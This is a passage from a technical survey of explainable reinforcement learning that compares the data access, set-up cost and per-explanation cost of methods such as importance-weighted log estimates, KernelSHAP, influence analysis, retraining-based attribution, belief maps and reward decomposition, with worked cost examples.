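The gridworld log with the random choice in state 1 shows the effect. Half of all episodes start in state 1 and spend an average of two steps there, so state 1 receives 1/4 of the visits instead of the correct 1/7. The one-step weight is 2 for East and 0 for North. These weights average 1, so the weighted share is still 1/4. A model trained on this data would learn that the probability of East given y = 1 is 1/2, when it should be 1/3. Weighting each visit by the product of the ratios for all earlier steps in the episode gives the correct shares but brings back the exponential growth.

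Beechey and Şimşek's tests still favour the weighting. In Mastermind-222, it reduced the error of behaviour and prediction models trained on the buffer, although models trained with on-policy data were more accurate. In a seven-state gridworld, the raw weights gave worse results than no weights. The best off-policy results came from normalised weights, which are the raw weights divided by their sum within each training batch.

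The improvement may come from the buffer being finite, since the average weight can't explain it. If earlier versions of the policy rarely took the final policy's action in some state, the few steps with very large weights may be missing from the buffer, and that state then gets too little weight overall. States where the earlier versions already acted like the final one would then get relatively more weight, and these may be closer to the states the final policy visits.

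Beechey and Şimşek's test of clipping gives some support to this explanation. They limited the weights to ranges from 0.01–1.99 to 0.002–1.998, and the narrower ranges gave less accurate models. The upper limits are almost the same, so the difference probably comes from how much weight remains on steps where the final policy would have acted differently. Calculating the exact ratio of visit shares would test this more directly, and is feasible in an environment as small as Mastermind-222.

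### Missing states and actions

Weighting changes how much each recorded case counts, but it can't supply missing cases. If the log contains no visits to a state, there are no cases to weight. If the policy takes an action that the logging policy never takes, computing that action's weight would require dividing by zero.

Normalised weights can hide this problem. Suppose a policy gives drug A to half of its patients and drug B to the other half, but the doctors in the log always gave A. Each recorded patient gets a weight of 0.5/1 = 0.5. If A always works and B never does, the policy's true success rate is 50%. Normalised weights give an estimate of 100%, because normalising scales up the patients who received A to represent everyone. The problem is visible in the average weight before normalising, which is 0.5 instead of 1 because the log has no data on half of the policy's choices.

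A fitted model will still return an estimate for drug B, but that estimate depends entirely on the assumption that B works like the treatments in the log.

### How much background data SHAP needs

The SHAP package fills in hidden features from recorded states, called its background data. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) tested how many of these states the package needs to explain a policy.

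The study used KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. KernelSHAP samples subsets of features, fills in the other features with values from a set of background states, queries the policy, and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. If it tries 2,000 subsets with each of 100 background states, one explanation takes 200,000 policy queries and no environment steps. With 10 background states, it takes 20,000 queries.

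Engelhardt and colleagues recorded ten episodes from each of six trained agents and reduced them to between 1 and 100 background states, either by random choice or by clustering, which replaces each group of similar states with its average. They used these background states to explain 1,000 states and compared the results with explanations that used 1,000 background states. The table gives the error with 10 background states, calculated from their fitted curves and measured in standard deviations of the agent's action. The last column gives the correlation between a feature's average importance and the agent's return without that feature.

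| Environment | Features | Error, random choice | Error, clustering | Correlation with return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.83 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.91 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| Walker2D | 17 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.69 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.07 | 0.04 | −0.53 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.56 |

When the background states were chosen at random, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Choosing them by clustering was more accurate and took tens of seconds, whereas computing the SHAP values took hours. Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that five background states are sufficient, but they only require the error to be well below the ordinary spread of the SHAP values, and an error of that size could still change the order of the less important features.

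The comparison measures consistency rather than accuracy because the reference values also treat the features as independent. Adding background data doesn't prevent impossible combinations of features. Cluster averages can also be misleading. If a robot always has one leg forward and the other back, averaging its two positions puts both legs in the middle.

SHAP explanations also depend on the source of the background data. SHAP explains how the chosen action differs from the policy's average action on the background states. If those states come from patients treated by a doctor instead of by the policy, the average changes, which changes the explanation.

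Engelhardt and colleagues measured each feature's effect on performance by replacing one feature at a time with its average value and running the agent for 100 episodes. Hiding features with higher SHAP importance usually reduced the return more. The exception was Hopper, a one-legged robot, where hiding any feature reduced the return sharply and by almost the same amount. SHAP measures how much a feature changes the action, but a small change in action may be enough to make the robot fall.

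When Engelhardt and colleagues trained new Hopper agents without one of the features, most earned returns of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original. The original agent may therefore depend on a feature that the task doesn't require.

Computing the SHAP values needs only recorded states and policy queries, but the performance test also needs a simulator. Hiding a feature changes the agent's actions and therefore the states that follow, and an analyst with only a log can't observe those new states.

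### Records that dominate an estimate

An estimate from a log may depend heavily on a few unusual records. Gottesman and colleagues look for these by calculating how much deleting each record would change the estimate, as a fraction of the estimate.

For importance sampling, this takes one line of arithmetic. If N weighted returns have an average of V, deleting an episode with weight w and return g changes the average by

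(V − w g) / (N − 1)

The hypotension data used for evaluation contains 346 patient histories, averaging about 20 steps each. If a deterministic policy agreed with the doctors on 83% of steps, only about nine histories would match it at every step, each with a weight of about 37. If all the returns were similar, removing one of those nine would change the estimate by about 10%.

Gottesman and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation for their main experiments. It estimates the return after each state and action by adding the recorded reward to its own estimate for the next state and the action the policy would choose there, without multiplying weights. In the version they tested, each estimate is an average over similar recorded transitions. Deleting a transition changes the averages that include it, which in turn changes the estimates for earlier states.

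Gottesman and colleagues derive exact formulas that reuse the original fit, so they don't have to refit the model for each of the 6,863 transitions. With these formulas, calculating a transition's effect on one estimated value takes constant time.

If no transition changes the estimate by more than 5%, Gottesman and colleagues consider the estimate apparently reliable. Otherwise, an expert checks whether the flagged transitions are typical. No expert is needed to tell that the data is inadequate when a transition leads to a state where no similar patient received the treatment the policy would give. The researchers call this a dead end.

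They tested this in a cancer simulator, where they knew the policy's true value. The method flagged nothing in a dataset that gave an error below 1%, and it found a dead end in one that gave an error of 38%. In two other datasets, it flagged transitions for an expert to check. The error was 8% where those transitions were typical of treated patients and 23% where they were extreme outliers.

In the intensive-care data, the method flagged six transitions, which an intensive-care doctor helped interpret. One had an influence of 29% on the estimate. It began with a sharp drop in blood pressure that nobody treated, although the patient was alert and had normal urine output. The doctor thought the reading was probably a measurement error or a harmless dip. When Gottesman and colleagues replaced the reading with the patient's last normal value, the method no longer flagged the transition. Another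 transition seemed to show late treatment, which the doctor attributed to an incorrect timestamp.

Checking six transitions instead of 6,863 saves a lot of work, and at least two of the six probably contained errors. But the study was retrospective, so nobody knows how patients would have done under the policy or whether the corrections made the estimate more accurate. The method can also miss errors that affect many records. If a monitor always reads ten points too low, deleting one reading changes the estimate very little.

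The flagged records also depend on the estimator. In the cancer data, three forms of importance sampling gave three different lists of the five most influential episodes.

### Tracing a decision to training data

Influential transitions explain an estimate of a policy's value, but not why the policy chose an action. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) look for the training data behind a decision by deleting groups of recorded trajectories and retraining the agent. The agent learns only from recorded data (offline reinforcement learning), so retraining it takes no environment steps.

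Deshmukh and colleagues use a sequence model to convert each trajectory into a list of numbers. They then group similar trajectories into clusters and retrain the agent once for each cluster, leaving that cluster out. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes the agent's action, but even 60 trajectories form about 10¹⁸ possible sets, and testing each one would take a complete training run.

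Their gridworld data had 60 trajectories in 10 clusters. For the Atari game Seaquest, they cut 717 trajectories into 30-step pieces and obtained 8 clusters. For HalfCheetah, they cut 1,000 into 25-step pieces and obtained 10 clusters. One retraining per cluster makes 28 retrainings, or 31 training runs including the three original agents. Leaving out one trajectory at a time would have taken 1,777 retrainings.

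To explain an action, the method queries all the retrained agents in the same state and finds those whose actions differ most from the original agent's. If several tie, it chooses the one whose training data changed least. Each explanation therefore takes about ten policy queries. The analyst needs the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings, which someone who receives only the finished policy won't have.

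As written, the algorithm always selects exactly one cluster, even when no retrained agent changes its action, because all the clusters then tie. If the agent can learn the same behavior from either of two clusters, deleting only one may leave the action unchanged, so the action is attributed to neither.

Retraining can also change an action by chance. Deshmukh and colleagues keep the settings and starting weights the same, but deleting any tenth of the data might change some decisions. Retraining on datasets with random portions removed would show how often this happens, but would require more training runs.

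In a study with a simple navigation task, Deshmukh and colleagues found that people misidentified the factors behind a decision 30% of the time on average. This is some evidence that people need help with such attributions, but it doesn't show that the method's attributions are correct.

A long trajectory can contain several kinds of behaviour, so Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide offline trajectories into segments and attribute actions to the behaviours in them rather than to whole trajectories. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) points out that clusters of trajectories can be hard to interpret. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) applies data attribution to online learning, where the agent keeps collecting new data as its policy changes.

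### Why intended outcomes need training records

Knowing which data shaped a decision doesn't reveal what result the agent learned to expect from it. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) calls this expected result the intended outcome and proves that an analyst can't, in general, recover it from the agent's value estimates after training.

Their proof uses an environment where the agent first chooses between two actions, one leading to state A and the other to state B. Neither action earns a reward. In each state, the better final action earns 2 and the other earns 1. Both first actions are therefore worth 2, so there are two equally good plans. Someone who knows only that the starting state is worth 2 can't tell which plan produced that estimate.

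The example doesn't fully support the conclusion, because an analyst who also has the action values in A and B, the transition model and the agent's first action can easily work out the rest of the plan. A slightly different example is stronger. Suppose an action ends the episode with a reward of 0, 5 or 10, and an agent values it at the average of the rewards received so far. One agent has received 0 and 10, while another has received 5 twice. Both value the action at 5, and all their other estimates can be the same. A simulator would show how often each reward occurs, but not which rewards each agent had learned to expect.

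Yau and colleagues therefore record the expected outcomes during training. For each state and action, they keep a belief map H, which gives the expected number of later visits to every state–action pair. In Q-learning, they update it with every step the agent learns from:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) counts the current visit, s′ is the next state, a′ is the highest-valued action in s′, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor.

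The agent's action values follow the same rule, with the reward in place of the visit count. If the action values and visit counts both start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding the results always gives the action value. In the gridworld, the final map for going East from state 1 contains one visit to each of the four states on the way to the goal, and the rewards for those visits add up to the return of 6.

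These records require no extra environment steps, but they can use a lot of memory. Taxi, one of the three test environments, has 500 states and six actions, or 3,000 state–action pairs. A complete set of maps would contain 3,000² = 9 million numbers, compared with 3,000 action values.

For larger environments, Yau and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the map, but the guarantee no longer holds because the network starts with random weights. Checking that the map gives the correct action value is also a weak test, since many sets of visits can add up to the same value.

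A blackjack example shows why the records can be useful even when a simulator is available. An agent trained on a small, fixed set of experiences had learned to overestimate its chance of going bust, so it stopped drawing cards early. The belief map revealed this overestimate, whereas simulating the agent's play would have shown only the real chance of going bust.

An analyst who didn't keep a belief map could rebuild it by replaying the training, but only if every update was recorded in order. An ordinary replay buffer that discards old steps would not be enough.

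### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition gives a simpler training record. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) compares actions using a separate value for each type of reward. In the gridworld, the types could be a penalty for moving and a reward for reaching the goal. From state 1, the movement penalty is 4 for going East and 5 for going North first. Both routes earn the goal reward of 10, so the agent prefers East only because it saves a move.

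A full comparison can be long when there are many reward types. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimum sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose one treatment is better than another by 3 points for blood pressure and 1 point for alertness, but worse by 2 points for side effects. The advantage in blood pressure alone outweighs the side effects, so the explanation can leave out alertness.

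The values for the separate reward types add up correctly only if the agent learns them all for the same policy. If it learned each value using the best next action for that reward type alone, the values would belong to different policies, and their sum would not be the value of any one policy.

The analyst also needs the separate reward for each type. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018), programmers define the reward types by annotating the program, and the agent learns from the combined rewards. A log that contains only the total reward may not be enough, because different combinations of rewards can give the same total.

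If the log contains the separate rewards, an analyst can estimate the expected return from each type of reward after training, but these estimates have the same problems with weighting and missing actions as any other estimate from a log. They describe the policy's consequences, not the values the agent used when it learned to act. They also can't include anything the designer left out of the reward. In the hypotension study, the reward depended only on blood pressure, so splitting it would not reveal a trade-off between raising blood pressure and giving a patient too much fluid.

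## Costs compared across methods

Researchers report the costs of explanation methods in hours, training updates, environment steps, policy queries or tokens, usually on different tasks and machines. The main surveys sort methods by criteria other than cost, so they don't provide a common comparison.

Saulières classifies methods by what they explain and how. Milani and colleagues focus on evaluating explanations by fidelity, performance on the task, relevance to the audience, and the mental effort needed to understand them. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Qing, Liu and colleagues sort methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task, and say that the field still lacks standard evaluation criteria. Bekkemoen's *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (2023) reviews 189 studies and lists each one's scope, focus and test environment,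 along with whether it included a user study and whether its code is open.

None of these surveys organises methods by run time or by whether they need a simulator. A method's test environment is a poor guide to whether it needs one. EDGE, for example, was tested on simulated robots but needs only recordings.

Some studies compare methods on the same task. Saulières describes a user study that compared HIGHLIGHTS summaries, the same summaries with saliency maps, graphs of the agent's behaviour, and a mixture of graphs and maps. Other researchers have compared four kinds of explanation in Pacman. The surveys cite these studies for how well people understood the agent, and those results don't show how much computation each explanation took.

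### Seven methods on one computer

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) timed seven feature-attribution methods on the same tasks and the same PC. The paper's own method, TabularSHAP, fits an ensemble of decision trees to recorded states and actions, then calculates Shapley values for the trees. Perturbation saliency, SARFA and TabularLIME change the inputs and query the agent. DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients work backwards through the agent's network.

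In Lunar Lander, which has 8 features and 4 actions, every method took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation. But in a basketball game with 520 features and 52 actions, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per explanation, while GradientSHAP and TabularLIME averaged around 10 seconds. At those speeds, explaining all 18,889 recorded states from the game would take about a minute with TabularSHAP and more than two days with either of the other two.

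These times are per explained state, and Xiong and colleagues give no separate time for fitting TabularSHAP's trees. They also ran every method with its default settings. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all 520 features, so GradientSHAP's 10 seconds on a four-layer network is probably due more to the implementation than to gradient methods in general.

The fastest method did not score best on every measure. When Xiong and colleagues replaced features with zeros and checked whether the action changed, TabularSHAP scored best in seven of eight comparisons. When they added a little noise to the features, TabularLIME scored best in both Lunar Lander and the basketball game. Neither test is decisive, since zeros and noise can both produce impossible states.

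None of the seven methods uses rollouts, so the benchmark can't show how much more an analyst would pay to explain outcomes.

A possible successor, EvalXRL, is a design without results so far. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan to give a coding agent (a language model that can write and run programs) a deliberately broken reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method. The repair score is

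(P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

where the three values are the agent's performance after the repair, before the repair, and without the fault. The main result for each method is how much it raises this score above that of a coder with no explanation method. That baseline is useful for judging cost too, because it shows whether an explanation was worth producing at all.

Rachum and colleagues plan to count tool calls as a rough measure of efficiency. One call could make nine policy queries or run millions of environment steps, so the benchmark would also have to log queries and steps to measure cost. Every coder also gets the source code, the network's weights and the ability to retrain, so the results won't show which methods work with less access. Blur-based saliency needs only policy queries, and VIPER, a decision-tree distillation method, can work from queries and ordinary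 interaction, although the paper says that saliency and decision-tree distillation require model internals.

### Access and cost by method family

The table puts the requirements from earlier sections into one format. The figures 738 and 5,904 are for an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, with outcomes between 0 and 1. The other figures come from different tasks and machines, so they indicate scale but can't be used to rank the methods.

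| Method family | Required access | Set-up cost | Cost per explanation | What drives growth | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing inputs | Policy queries | Almost none | One query per feature or patch, plus one | Features or patches | Effect of each input on the action |
| Gradient attribution | Policy internals | Almost none | One or more forward and backward passes | Network size | Sensitivity of the action to its inputs |
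| Sampled Shapley values, behaviour | Policy queries, on-policy episodes | Collecting states that match | 5,904 queries per feature | Features, accuracy, rarity of matches | Each feature's share of an action's probability |
| Sampled Shapley values, outcome | As for behaviour, plus a resettable simulator | Collecting states that match | 5,904 rollouts per feature | As for behaviour, plus episode length | Each feature's share of the expected return |
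| Trained Shapley models (FastSVERL) | Policy queries, on-policy episodes; for outcomes, also new interaction or suitable stored data | About 1.9 million updates for behaviour in Mastermind-463 | One forward pass | Variety of states, changes in the policy | Approximate Shapley values |
| Exact action importance (HXP) | Transition model, deterministic policy | None | Up to bᵏ scenarios per action | Horizon k, possible next states b | Probability that a condition holds k steps later |
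| Comparing actions by rollouts | Resettable simulator, policy queries | None | 738 rollouts per action | Actions, episode length, accuracy | Expected outcome after each action |
| Summaries of key moments (HIGHLIGHTS) | Episodes, action values | None | One step and one query per state scored | Episodes searched | Gap between the best and worst actions |
| Imitation by a decision tree (VIPER) | New interaction, policy queries | About 1.6 million steps for Pong | One pass down the tree | Complexity of the policy | A simpler policy that usually agrees |
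| Decisive steps from recordings (EDGE) | Recorded episodes | About 12 hours for Pong | At most 0.002 seconds | Number and length of episodes | Steps that predict the final reward |
| Decisive steps from interaction (StateMask) | New interaction, policy queries | 800 to 80 million training steps | One mask evaluation per step | Difficulty of the task | Steps where random actions lower the return |
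| Resampling a chain of thought | Ability to continue a given text | None | About 30 million tokens for an average solution | Square of the text's length | Effect of each sentence on the final answer |
| Retraining without some of the data | Training data and algorithm | 8 to 10 retrainings | About 10 queries | Groups of data | Which data shaped an action |
| Training records (belief maps, reward decomposition) | Access during training | Extra values to learn and store | Reading stored values | State–action pairs, reward types | Outcomes or rewards the agent learned to expect |
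| Weighted estimates from a log | Log with action probabilities, policy queries | Collecting the log | One weighted average | Exponential in episode length | The policy's expected return |

Most methods that produce explanations very quickly need a lot of set-up first. Methods that change inputs or use gradients need little set-up and are also quick to run, but they only explain how the action depends on the inputs.

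### One decision explained four ways

Suppose an agent has 8 features and 4 actions, episodes last 50 steps, and returns are between 0 and 1. An analyst wants to explain the first action of an episode, so each rollout takes 50 environment steps.

Changing one feature at a time takes 9 policy queries, one for the original state and one for each change. Comparing the four actions with 738 rollouts each takes 4 × 738 × 50 = 147,600 environment steps. To get outcome Shapley values, the analyst could run 738 rollouts for each of the 2⁸ = 256 subsets of features, which takes 256 × 738 × 50 = 9,446,400 steps. Permutation sampling needs 2,952 pairs of rollouts per feature, or 8 × 2,952 × 2 × 50 = 2,361,600 steps.

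| Explanation | 8 features | 16 features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one feature at a time | 9 queries | 17 queries | Exact, for the replacement values chosen |
| Comparing 4 actions | 147,600 steps | 147,600 steps | Each action's expected return to within 0.05 |
| Outcome Shapley values, all subsets | 9.4 million steps | 2.4 billion steps | Each subset's expected return to within 0.05 |
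| Outcome Shapley values, permutation sampling | 2.4 million steps | 4.7 million steps | Each feature's Shapley value to within 0.05 |

The 95% confidence applies to each estimate separately, so with four actions there is up to a 19% chance that at least one estimate is off by more than 0.05. The difference between two actions' returns has a wider margin of error, about 0.07.

The two Shapley figures are even less comparable. A Shapley value is a weighted average over many subsets, so independent errors in the subsets' returns partly cancel. Estimating the final value to within 0.05 therefore takes only 738 × 2Σw² rollouts per subset, where w stands for the weights in the Shapley formula. For 8 features, 2Σw² is about 0.076, so 57 rollouts per subset are enough. Running 738 per subset gives Shapley values to within about 0.014.

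At equal accuracy, covering all the subsets takes about 730,000 steps, less than a third as many as permutation sampling. By these bounds, permutation sampling takes fewer steps once there are 12 or more features. With 16 features, 13 rollouts per subset are enough, but there are 65,536 subsets, so covering them all takes about 43 million steps, nine times as many as permutation sampling.

The average contribution is smaller when there are more features, so an error of 0.05 is a larger fraction of it. Keeping that fraction constant would raise the number of steps permutation sampling requires for 16 features from 4.7 million to about 19 million.

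All the Shapley figures assume that the analyst can draw visited states that match the explained state on any subset of features. Permutation sampling with 8 features uses 47,232 rollouts, and each rollout needs at least one such state. If finding each match took 10,000 steps on average and the analyst never reused a match, the search would take 472 million steps, 200 times as many as the rollouts themselves take.

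If the agent can't return to the explained state within an episode, the shortcut for outcome values lets the analyst reuse one set of rollouts per action for every subset. With 4,061 rollouts per action, or about 812,000 steps, the estimates of all four returns are within 0.025 of the true values at 95% confidence. If the averaged action probabilities are exact, every Shapley value is then within 0.05. In this case, explaining the outcome by features takes the same number of steps for 8, 16 or 60 features, about five and a half times as many as comparing the actions.

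Running time depends on the simulator's speed. At 0.1 milliseconds per step, 2.4 million steps take four minutes. At 10 milliseconds, they take six and a half hours. On a real robot that takes 20 steps a second, even comparing the four actions would require two hours of movement, and someone would have to return the robot to the same position 2,952 times.

### When training an explainer pays

Let F again be the set-up cost, c the cost of each explanation without the trained explainer, and d the cost of each explanation with it. The total cost of m explanations is mc without the explainer and F + md with it, so training the explainer lowers the total cost once m exceeds F / (c − d).

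Suppose that training an explainer for the agent above takes 20 million environment steps, and that each explanation then takes none. Permutation sampling takes 2.36 million steps per explanation, so the trained explainer uses fewer steps in total from the ninth explanation onward. It uses fewer than running 57 rollouts for every subset from the 28th explanation, and fewer than running 738 rollouts for every subset from the third. Comparing a trained explainer with an inefficient alternative can therefore make it look much better than it is.

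The methods should also be compared at equal accuracy. If the trained explainer has a typical error of 0.1, permutation sampling needs only a quarter of the steps to match it. Training then saves steps overall from the 34th explanation instead of the ninth.

FastSVERL shows how much the required accuracy can affect the number of explanations needed before training saves computation. Its two behaviour models for Mastermind-463 took about 1.9 million training updates. If one update takes as much computation as 200 policy queries, which is only a guess, that is equivalent to about 380 million queries. Sampling the 36 Shapley values separately to within 0.05 takes 212,544 queries per explanation, so training saves computation after about 1,800 explanations. Sampling them to within about 0.003 takes 69 million queries, so training saves computation after six explanations, provided that the trained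 models are that accurate.

Based on the timings from Xiong and colleagues, if collecting data and fitting the trees for TabularSHAP took an hour, TabularSHAP would take less total time than TabularLIME after about 360 explanations in the basketball game. In Lunar Lander, where no method took more than 0.15 seconds per explanation, this would require at least 24,000 explanations.

Work on other kinds of models shows the same trade-off. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) compares an explainer trained once with methods that run a new optimisation for every case. Training sometimes accounts for most of the explainer's total run time, which can make the per-case methods look faster, but their run time rises sharply as the number of cases grows.

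Training an explainer is harder to justify when the policy changes, because each new version needs its own explainer. The number of explanations per version must then exceed F / (c − d). For example, if a developer wants 5 explanations at each of 100 checkpoints during training, permutation sampling takes 500 × 2.36 million, or about 1.2 billion, steps with the figures above. Training a new explainer for every checkpoint takes 2 billion steps, although for a single policy, nine explanations would be enough to justify the training.

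Updating the explainer instead of retraining it from scratch could reverse this result. If each update takes a tenth of the original training, the total is 20 million + 99 × 2 million = 218 million steps, less than a fifth of the total for sampling. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and FastSVERL needed around ten explanation updates per agent update to keep up with a changing policy.

Sampling also involves repeated work, which c should include: a new policy visits different states, so the analyst has to refresh the buffer of matching states. Someone who needs an answer within a second may want a trained explainer even if they need too few explanations to make up for the training, because sampling would take too long.

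### Cheaper methods that answer other questions

The break-even formula applies only if both methods estimate the same quantity. Suppose an analyst wants to know B but uses a cheaper method that estimates A. If the estimate is an unbiased average of N samples with variance σ², its mean squared error as an estimate of B is

σ²/N + (A − B)²

More samples reduce sampling error, but not the error from measuring the wrong quantity. The method that needs fewer samples would still have this second error after a million repetitions.

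In the worked example, the 9 queries might show that the agent's action depends mostly on its speed. The analyst still wouldn't know whether another action would have earned more reward, because the policy was never run after a different action. Similarly, comparing the four actions doesn't show which feature the agent relied on. The SHAP results for Hopper show how much two such answers can differ.

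*Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) applies SHAP, LIME and a method that tracks the learning process to the same two checkpoints of a cybersecurity agent. SHAP and LIME explain what drives a decision at each checkpoint. The third method shows how the agent's value estimates and preferences changed between the two checkpoints. Running SHAP at more checkpoints would show the changes in finer detail, but not which updates caused them.

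A method that uses only recorded play is enough if it answers the user's question. Xiong and colleagues describe a bot in an action game that attacked twice before using a special skill, where expert players would attack once. Engineers applied TabularSHAP to recorded play and found that the main reason was an input marking the skill as unavailable. The input was wrong because of a programming bug, and after they fixed it, the bot learned the expert sequence. Finding that input with rollouts would have taken longer.

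A method that needs few samples can also help an analyst decide where to use one that needs many. Comparing actions at 1,000 different decisions would take 147.6 million environment steps if each decision is at the start of an episode. If the agent stores action values, the analyst can rank the decisions by their HIGHLIGHTS scores with 1,000 queries, then compare actions only at the top 10, which takes about 1.5 million steps. But the ranking can miss dangers that the agent hasn't learned about. Testing another 10 randomly chosen decisions doubles the number of steps and has only a 40% chance of including a bad decision if 5% of the rest are bad.
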